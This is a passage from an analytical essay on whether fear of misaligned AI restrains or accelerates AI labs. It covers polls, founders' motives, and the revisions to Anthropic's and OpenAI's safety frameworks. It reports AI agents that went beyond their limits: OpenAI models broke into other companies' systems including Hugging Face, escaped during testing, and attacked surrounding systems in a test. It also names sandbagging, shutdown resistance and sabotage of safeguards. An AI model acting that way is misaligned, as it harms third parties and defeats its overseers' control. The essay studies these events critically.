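Measured support for leading the AI race varies with how pollsters ask about it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that most of a panel of Americans considered US leadership in AI crucial when asked to rate its importance from 0 to 10. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for the US to lead in AI. Neither question involved a trade-off.

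Pollsters who do force a choice get a different answer. In April 2026, most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). A year earlier, most voters in a survey of 2,299 also chose stricter rules over competitiveness, although most of the sample also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants limits on AI, paid for a March 2026 poll that also found guardrails more popular than leading China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*).

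These results count against the idea that voters are forcing American politicians to race. They are weaker evidence that voters would support a slowdown once it had drawbacks. Respondents who favor "stricter rules" may have data protection in mind rather than a halt to training, and saying in a poll that they would accept second place to China has no consequences for them.

Public pressure to slow down looks weaker in China. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University figures on whether people think AI does more good than harm. Over 85% of Chinese respondents thought so, but fewer than 45% of Americans did. People can expect benefits from AI and still fear losing control of it, so the gap is weak evidence of how either public would regard a verified agreement to develop it slowly.

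### Researchers, officials and the missing experiment

AI researchers take the extreme risks seriously but disagree about how fast AI should advance. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They were divided on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found that 400 registered US voters favoured slower development than 120 AI experts did. Knowing more about AI does not seem to make people keener to slow it, although the experts' careers in the field may also affect their views. Both surveys are now old. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company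 employees signed a letter asking for help to pace development, but the signatories are not a representative sample.

Public opinion may not match the opinions of people likely to hold power. In 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

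Evidence about officials themselves is limited. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that support for regulating AI rose between 2022 and 2023 and was lower among Republicans. But local officials do not decide how fast companies such as OpenAI train models, and they may support regulation for reasons other than fear of misalignment.

A randomised experiment on national officials, legislators and their senior staff would be more informative. Each participant would read about an American company ready to begin a large training run. Half would read that the company's current model has tried to escape human control, and half that it has passed every test. Within each half, some would read that a Chinese rival was careful and others that it was reckless. Participants would then decide whether to delay the run, let it proceed or pay to speed it up, and estimate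 the risks of each choice.

More delays after the escape attempt would support the restraint claim. If the reckless rival made participants speed up, and did so most among those who rated the danger of AI highest, that would support the spur claim. Similar choices in every group would support the no-effect claim. The participants would still risk nothing, so the researchers should also check whether the legislators' answers predicted their votes over the next few years.

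## Why people who feared AI founded AI companies

Participants in wargames and surveys risk nothing by their answers, but the founders of several AI companies faced a similar choice with their own careers and money at stake. They thought advanced AI might be catastrophic and that somebody else would build it if they didn't, so they started companies to build it themselves. Their letters and essays are the best documentary evidence for the claim that fear of misaligned AI spurs development, although misalignment was often not their greatest fear.

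### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. A year later Legg called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", according to NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. He also discussed the dangers with job applicants to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, who became chief operating officer, told TIME that conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future.

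Legg did not conclude that DeepMind should wait. He doubted that anyone could make human-level AI safe before understanding how it would work. He also warned in 2011 that an arms race might follow if large companies or governments began to panic in secret.

Hassabis hoped to prevent a race by gathering the best researchers into one project. *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, describes a plan for elite scientists to work single-mindedly on safe superintelligence in a secluded research centre, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*. He sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, mainly because Google could promise enough computing power, and Google agreed to create a safety and ethics review board.

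This reasoning doesn't involve a careless rival. Fear affected how DeepMind's founders wanted to build AI, but Hassabis had another reason to build it. According to the reviewer, he sees himself as a pure scientist and wants to surpass Newton and Einstein.

### OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. If AI was coming anyway, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a non-profit. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

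OpenAI launched that December. Musk had already attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt that Musk had used what he heard there to double-cross him.

The rivalry immediately affected spending. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff large counteroffers, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, to offer recruits whatever it took. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," Musk wrote, adding that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of the lab's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

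That fear is about who will control AI, and it presupposes that someone can. Musk gave the same reason two months later, writing that he and his co-founders had created OpenAI so that AI's power would be "not controlled by any one company or person". In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, said the goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis might create one, and told him that the control he was demanding over OpenAI would let him do the same.

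Fear of misalignment appears in the private record, but less often. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes notes of a 2017 call in which Sutskever suggested that the mission was to "minimize ex risk [existential risk] by building friendly AGI". In January 2018 Brockman urged Musk to support more work on safety and control, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He added that OpenAI was unwilling to destroy the world in a close race.

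The closest thing to evidence that fear of AI spurred people to found an AI company is Musk's testimony in court. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI would not exist if Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had not called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about potentially sentient AI. If Page really did not mind AI replacing people, Musk had reason to think Google would take too little care. But Musk testified about a decade after the event, in a case where it helped him to say he had acted for humanity's sake.

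OpenAI's founders soon decided that they had to lead the field. In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a list of what OpenAI needed in order "to be in the business of building safe AGI". The list began with having the best AI results each year and also called for 5,000 graphics processors, the chips used in training, instead of 600. By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google without drastic change, and he soon left. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019. Altman testified that this was the only way to raise the money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

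### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI to behave well, and that competition might lead companies or countries to deploy systems they couldn't trust. It gives safety research as the main reason for building advanced AI. The most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models, so a laboratory that fell far behind could not study these problems and methods.

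This argument requires Anthropic to be near the front of the field, but not to win. The essay acknowledges that safety-minded research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. For that reason, Anthropic generally did not publish work that made models more capable, and in 2022 it kept the first version of its chatbot, Claude, for research.

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. On 15 May he wrote in an email that buying graphics processors was "necessary" and that xAI should pay for them, according to a court document in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He mentioned a benefit to Twitter's recommendation algorithm but did not mention safety. In public, he argued that an AI built to seek the truth about the universe would probably spare humans, because they are an interesting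 part of it.

A person can sincerely want everyone to stop and still build if others don't. But the pause would have barely affected xAI, which had no powerful model to stop training, while holding back its established rivals. The judge in Musk's case against OpenAI called it "ironic" that Musk was starting a company in the same field despite the risks he described, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*.

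Sutskever left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence with two partners in June 2024. They promised to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. This was a response to one fault of earlier AI companies, their dependence on products, and would protect the work from commercial pressure. But the founders still planned to raise their AI's capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

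### The trusted-builder argument

The founders' reasons differ, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. Somebody will build dangerous AI whatever we do.
2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on who builds it.
3. We would be more careful than whoever would otherwise build it.
4. Our joining in will not speed up the field enough to cancel the benefit.

If all four premises are true, a person who fears AI has good reason to build it. Suppose, for illustration, that the existing developers would run a 20% risk of catastrophe. A more careful company, which would run a 10% risk, enters with a one in four chance of building the decisive system. The overall risk falls to 17.5%. But if the extra competition makes the other developers hurry and their risk rises above about 23%, the careful company's entry increases the overall risk.

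Altman had fair grounds in 2015 for thinking that somebody would build advanced AI, since DeepMind was trying to and had Google's money. But joining in is harmless only if others would have built it just as soon anyway, not just eventually. Each new company also made it look more certain to the next founder that somebody would build it. The LessWrong reviewer thinks Mallaby leans too far towards calling the race inevitable. The reviewer takes the book to show that Altman and Musk started the race for reasons unrelated to China, and adds that states more hostile to each other than the United States and China have agreed on nuclear non-proliferation.

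If the danger is a dictator, it is easy to accept that the builder matters. If the danger is misalignment, whether the builder matters depends on how hard alignment is. Anthropic's essay describes three possibilities. If alignment is easy, almost any competent company will manage it, and if it is practically impossible, even the most careful company will fail. Care makes the most difference in the cases between, where catastrophe is plausible but hard work can prevent it. The trusted-builder argument is therefore strongest for someone who is moderately afraid. A founder who became convinced that alignment was impossible would have to stop, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would.

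Each founder's claim to be more careful than the others has fared worse, since they cannot all have been right. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, even though one of its founders had called AI the century's greatest risk. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis distrusted OpenAI in turn. In January 2016 he wrote to Musk that giving AI research away, as OpenAI then intended, was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange. Sutskever replied to his colleagues that OpenAI could share less as it got closer to building AI, and that openness helped recruitment for the time being. Musk later distrusted OpenAI too and started xAI.

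Even a more careful founder may not be able to keep the company careful. In November 2015 Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI could release technology that might endanger humanity. Another review of Mallaby's book, in The Wire, lists OpenAI's non-profit board and a review panel at DeepMind's health division among a series of failed attempts to govern AI. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

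The evidence counts most against the premise that joining the field does little to speed it up. OpenAI and DeepMind were bidding against each other for researchers before OpenAI had announced its existence. In 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that if OpenAI lacked the money to compete, it might be "making things worse" by publishing research that Google could copy for free. The largest acceleration came with ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the LessWrong review, OpenAI released it hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. If so, Anthropic's existence hurried a rival even though Anthropic had not released its own chatbot. Mallaby writes that after ChatGPT's success "the incentives for gradualism crumbled", and Hassabis told him "This is wartime" five months later.

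Without OpenAI, the race would probably have begun later, and DeepMind would have faced less pressure. Nobody can say how much later, because Google had the money and researchers to build something similar eventually. It is harder to judge whether the new companies' safety research was worth the lost time, because some of that research might not exist without them.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". He says the aim is to prove that a company can behave responsibly and to let competition spread its practices. This defence of Anthropic does not depend on it building the decisive system, and in November 2026 he denied that the strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". His main example of how practices spread is hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell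 the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

A careful company's influence on its competitors could matter more than building the decisive system itself. In the invented example, suppose that competitors copy the careful company and their risk falls from 20% to 15%. The overall risk then falls to about 14%. Without that influence, the careful company would need a 62.5% chance of building the decisive system, instead of 25%, to lower the overall risk as much.

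Amodei writes that a leading company has more influence over others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and he admits that the two effects are hard to separate. He thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension but that its record supports the strategy. He says it has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the company's 2023 essay, Matuschak had complained that the essay did not discuss how Anthropic would affect other laboratories. Amodei's account of hiring answers this, but it rests on his own recollection, and he does not name the practices that spread. Competition probably works best at spreading practices that attract staff and customers and require little sacrifice, such as publishing safety research. It is less likely to spread slower development, because a company that copies a slower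 rival gives up some of its chance to overtake that rival. Amodei seems to accept this, since his proposals for pacing AI rely on coordination and legislation.

Matuschak also complained that the essay did not discuss incentives. He argued that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist needed much more justification. Karpf noted that by September 2026 Anthropic was winning the race.

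Amodei's denial also applies less clearly to China. He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is a reason to stay ahead of them. In September he gave two reasons for this: Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and if they avoid those risks, they could use AI to dominate democracies militarily. The first reason is almost exactly the claim that fear of misaligned AI spurs people to build it, although in the same essay he asked American companies to slow down by as much as their lead allowed.

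Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that Amodei contradicts himself. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that the same systems will obey the state that owns them. Bauschard asks why anyone should expect the United States to control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. He also shares the worry in *The Manhattan Trap* that a large American lead might provoke China to strike first.

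The charge of contradiction is too strong, because Amodei considers both that China's AI might escape and that it might obey. Bauschard's question about American AI is harder to answer. A lead protects the United States only if the leader's AI stays under control, so fear of misalignment justifies staying ahead only to the extent that American companies are more careful than Chinese ones. Amodei asserts that they are, but one of the two things that convinced him to call for a slowdown was the break-in by agents from OpenAI, an American company.

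### Money, fame and the pleasure of discovery

A simpler explanation is that the founders wanted to be rich, famous or first, and that fear was a respectable reason to give in public. There is direct evidence of the wish for money. In 2017 OpenAI's Greg Brockman wrote in his private journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified in 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026) reports that he called becoming a billionaire a secondary motive, but one that "definitely mattered". It also reports his admission that he had never made the $100,000 donation he had mentioned when asking others to give.

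Musk wanted control as well as money. OpenAI says that in 2017 he demanded majority ownership, spoke of accumulating $80 billion for a city on Mars, and surprised his co-founders by talking about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI published this account while it was opposing him in court, and it chose which of Brockman's notes to release.

Discovery is a motive too. Mallaby recounts that when the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, why he did AI research despite expecting governments to misuse it, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Hinton founded none of these five companies, but Hassabis, judging by his ambitions, seems to have felt the same attraction.

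However, money does not explain everything. OpenAI paid its founding researchers $275,000 a year plus stock in Y Combinator, but one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Someone who only wanted money could have gone there. The founders also probably did not invent their fears for the public, because they expressed them to each other in private emails for years before any court made them disclose those emails.

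Private statements can still be self-interested. When Altman wrote to Musk in 2015, he was asking a very rich man, well known for fearing AI, to support a project. Brockman's line about everyone dying was in a message to OpenAI's largest donor, who was threatening to withdraw. Brockman's journal is better evidence because he was not trying to persuade anybody in it, and it mentions both the mission and the billion dollars.

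The trial did not decide between these motives. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose (Michigan Public, 2026). The judge had also told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (The Business Standard, *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*). The documents mostly concern OpenAI, so for Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence the public has to rely largely on what the founders chose to say.

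The emails establish that fear of Google's AI helped create OpenAI and made its founders spend more to catch up. They are much weaker evidence that the founders feared Google would lose control of its AI rather than keep control of it. They also can't show whether Altman, Musk and Brockman would have started an AI company without that fear. The best test would have been for Google to drop out or convince them that it was careful, but neither happened.

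## Companies' written promises to stop

The founders' private letters describe their fears but not what they would give up because of them. From 2023 their companies put some of what they would give up in writing. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, according to Anthropic's post introducing the third version of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). These safety frameworks set out in advance when a company will hold back a model. Comparing the successive versions shows how much of each promise survived.

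### How a safety framework works

A framework is a set of if-then rules. The company names a capability that could do great harm, chooses tests for it, sets a threshold and decides what it will do if a model crosses that threshold.

Before OpenAI releases a model, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires automated tests of how well the model finds and exploits flaws in software. An internal committee reviews the scores and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks human experts to study it further. A model at the "High" threshold can, for example, automate entire cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended systems, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A "Critical" model can carry out much worse attacks without human help, and OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The committee only makes recommendations.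 OpenAI's leaders make the decisions, and a committee of its board oversees them.

Many of the thresholds concern misuse. OpenAI tracks three capabilities. It tracks biological and chemical capability because people could use it to make weapons. It tracks hacking mainly because of criminals, but also worries that a model skilled enough to escape its test environment could disable the company's other defences. Only the third capability, self-improvement, is chiefly about keeping control of AI. A model reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement if it can do AI research entirely on its own, or if it speeds up progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months.

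OpenAI put the behaviours closest to misalignment (hiding abilities during tests, resisting shutdown and sabotaging safeguards) into "research categories". It studies these but has set no threshold at which they would trigger a halt. It said it did not yet understand these dangers well enough to track them like the others.

Anthropic currently lists four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in positions where sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and one for AI that automates research. Only a halt at one of the last two would support the claim that fear of misaligned AI restrains developers.

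### Anthropic's promise and its revisions

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The promise did not depend on what any rival did. But Anthropic defined only the early levels in detail and left the later ones largely blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned more.

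The next revisions kept the promise but loosened some of the rules around it. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating an AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards; reaching that point would instead lead to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic (2026) also admits on its policy page that it finished one round of testing three days after its three-month deadline. It lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below.

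In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards for the first time, mostly to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons. That month it also narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not require this protection.

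Under the policy then in force, if a model crossed the threshold for AI research, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

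Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The first list includes goals for security and alignment research, and regular public reports on risk. Anthropic calls the goals public targets, not hard commitments.

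Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) quotes a TIME interview in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change. He said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon that week over a $200 million contract, but a source familiar with the matter told reporters that the timing was unrelated.

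Anthropic also gave reasons other than competition. It had expected thresholds to be clear, but found that models could approach one without anyone being able to tell whether they had crossed it. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the results were no longer reassuring, but they did not prove danger either. Slower laboratory trials ended after more powerful models had appeared. The US government had shifted its focus from safety to competitiveness. Some safeguards that the old policy implied for later levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might also have been impossible for one company to achieve alone.

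### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model. In February this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress could double, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling is a demanding standard. If progress normally multiplied the effective scale of AI ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean multiplying it about 81-fold.

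If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, its obligations depend on its rivals:

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Yes, until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with one, or close to one, has contained the risk | Yes, until it matches their safety |
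| A close rival is careless | No |
| Anthropic cannot tell how careful its rivals are | No, though it promises to use its best judgement |

A third commitment applies when a rival has a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic would make a serious effort to match it, but would not necessarily delay anything. The company also says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which does not oblige it to pause.

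The second row is the cooperative choice in a stag hunt. But Anthropic asks for strong evidence about every relevant competitor, whereas in the worked example, at a 20% risk, cooperating required only 44% confidence in a single rival. The third row describes an ordinary close race, where the 2023 promise would have mattered most.

### OpenAI's framework and the rival clause

When OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, it said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). The April 2025 version dropped the "low" and "medium" labels and allowed OpenAI to release models rated "High" if they had sufficient safeguards.

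It also added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements for a capability if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one.

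Both companies thus made their caution depend on competitors. OpenAI can loosen its rules only if it has good evidence about a rival, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals. OpenAI's promise is therefore stronger, at least on paper, because it would still bind a company that knew nothing about its competitors.

OpenAI's promise to halt applies until the company has *specified* safeguards for a Critical model, and OpenAI writes the specification. Elsewhere the framework has a stricter requirement, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI also judges what is sufficient. A 2025 LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the text left open how sure OpenAI had to be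 that its safeguards worked.

### Did OpenAI cross its own line?

The first serious dispute came in February 2026, when OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability as High. Outside experts said the company had skipped the protections against misalignment that its framework requires for extensive internal use of such a model. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The framework is unclear on this point because that condition appears in the description of the danger but not in the list of required safeguards beside it.

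The argument became more serious in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents carried out a break-in whose targets included Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that several experts thought these models met the definition of Critical in OpenAI's framework, which would have obliged the company to halt. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported it. OpenAI did not answer the question and said it was conducting a review.

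A model is Critical for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Johnson conceded that the first criterion might require a more severe flaw than those in the break-in, such as one that gives control over the core of an operating system. The second seems to fit better, since the models worked by themselves for days and OpenAI had not told them to attack Hugging Face. But someone would still have to decide whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the method was new.

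On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. It paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation in *Path to Astra* (2026) and called Astra the first model to receive it, which implies that neither of the July models had qualified. Part of the evidence was that Astra had combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system, which is close to what Johnson had suggested might be missing in July. OpenAI's position is therefore defensible, but it did not publish this reasoning when people asked for it.

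In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and it had some evidence for this. In a test modelled on the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. But OpenAI had devised the test, set the standard and graded the result. It released Astra two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

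By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, as Axios reported on 18 August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). News had come out the day before that the company had broken up the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, though *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI disputes this. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach covering both training and release. The 2025 text had anticipated an update before any model became Critical, the highest threshold. The July break-in does suggest that rules centred on releases were too narrow, because both the escape and the attack happened during testing. Still, a company that rewrites its rules as a model reaches the highest threshold can make them stricter or looser.

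### A worn brake, or no brake at all

The promises may have restrained both companies until competitive pressure became too strong. They may also never have been binding, because each company wrote its own rules, judged its own test results and could change the rules or the tests.

The best evidence that written promises restrain developers concerns misuse. Anthropic says that its policy pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous material, because it needed them to meet its own standard for chemical and biological weapons. But it also describes the cost as reasonable, and it lists stronger safeguards and imitation by other companies as successes, not a delayed model. There is less evidence of restraint over misalignment. Anthropic dropped the self-copying trigger in 2024, left the later levels mostly undefined, and replaced the policy when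 it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the research threshold. OpenAI's delays to Astra that August are better evidence that a framework can restrain a company, although the threshold concerned hacking and OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing break-in.

Anthropic would have had little reason to remove a completely empty promise, so the removal suggests that it expected the old wording to cause problems. It may have feared an accusation of bad faith rather than a halt. Governments had also begun to take an interest, and California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish frameworks of this kind. OpenAI explained in May 2026 that it would meet such duties through a separate document, while the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI 2026) remained the basis for its wider practices. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal compliance.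 A company might reasonably avoid ambitious promises once regulators start reading them.

Most plausibly, the promises had some force while they were easy to keep, and the companies weakened them before keeping them became difficult. Anthropic concedes that when it dropped its commitment, the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". It acted more in anticipation of pressure from a rival than in response to it.

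### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic argues in its defence that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If one company pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to study advanced models and influence what others do. OpenAI has come to a similar view. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for pacing through government intervention and collective action by the companies, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a company holding back alone can lose ground.

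The worked example supports this defence, because slowing down against a fast rival loses the race without making a catastrophe any less likely. The argument is weaker if the company that stops still has some chance of winning, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues, or if its halt would change what others do. Anthropic believes its example does influence others, since it credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt theirs. Rivals that copy an inexpensive policy may still ignore an expensive halt, but a leading company that stopped training and published its reasons would give governments evidence that a policy document could not.

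Even if the defence is right, it justifies a smaller change than the one Anthropic made. It explains why a company might refuse an indefinite pause while others race, but not why it should refuse to pause for a fixed period, say four weeks, to investigate a model that had tried to escape, if its lead was large enough to allow the delay. Anthropic's remaining commitment covers that case only if the model is highly capable and the evidence of a lead is clear. Otherwise, the people running the company at the time decide whether to pause.

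## Models delayed and training paused

How the companies acted when a model worried them matters more than what they promised in writing. Since 2019 OpenAI and Anthropic have withheld models for a few weeks to about a year, and in 2026 both paused some of their training. Most of the delays were responses to possible misuse, while the training pauses and the cancellation of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra had more to do with misaligned behaviour.

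| Date | What the company held back | For how long | Fear named | Cost | Did a release move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI's full GPT-2 | 9 months | Misuse | Small, as it was not a product | Yes |
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic's first Claude | About a year | Hastening AI progress | A possible early lead in chatbots | Yes |
| August 2022 | OpenAI's GPT-4 | 7 months of testing | Misuse, errors and misalignment | Later sales | Unclear |
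| February 2026 | Part of Claude Mythos Preview's training | 3 days of training undone | Misalignment | Repeated training | No sign of it |
| April 2026 | Changes to Anthropic's training environments | About a month | Misalignment | Staff time | No sign of it |
| April 2026 | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | 2 months, until a safer version | Misuse | Sales to ordinary customers | Yes |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks | Misalignment and hacking ability | Lost training time | Possibly GPT-6 Astra's |
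| July 2026 | OpenAI's largest planned run | Until 28 August | Misalignment and hacking ability | Delay to later versions of Astra | Unclear |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Released 27 days after the warning | Hacking, by people or by the model | Later sales | Yes, by an unstated amount |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Misalignment and weak containment | Lost training time | No sign of it |
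| September 2026 | Training of OpenAI's most advanced models | 25 September to 1 October | Unauthorised actions by agents | About 6 days of training | No sign of it |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, with a successor in November | Misalignment | The planned October launch | Yes |

### Three early cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any piece of writing, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then outside researchers had published a similar model. GPT-2 is a famous example of caution at an AI company, but OpenAI's stated concern was misuse rather than misalignment, and it was not yet selling its models.

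Anthropic's case is more relevant, because it kept its first Claude for research in 2022 to avoid speeding up AI progress. It released Claude in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out. Anthropic stopped holding Claude back after a rival's release, but this was consistent with its reason for waiting, because Claude would by then add much less to what the public could already use. The wait probably cost Anthropic a good deal commercially, since ChatGPT had taken the market position Claude might have had.

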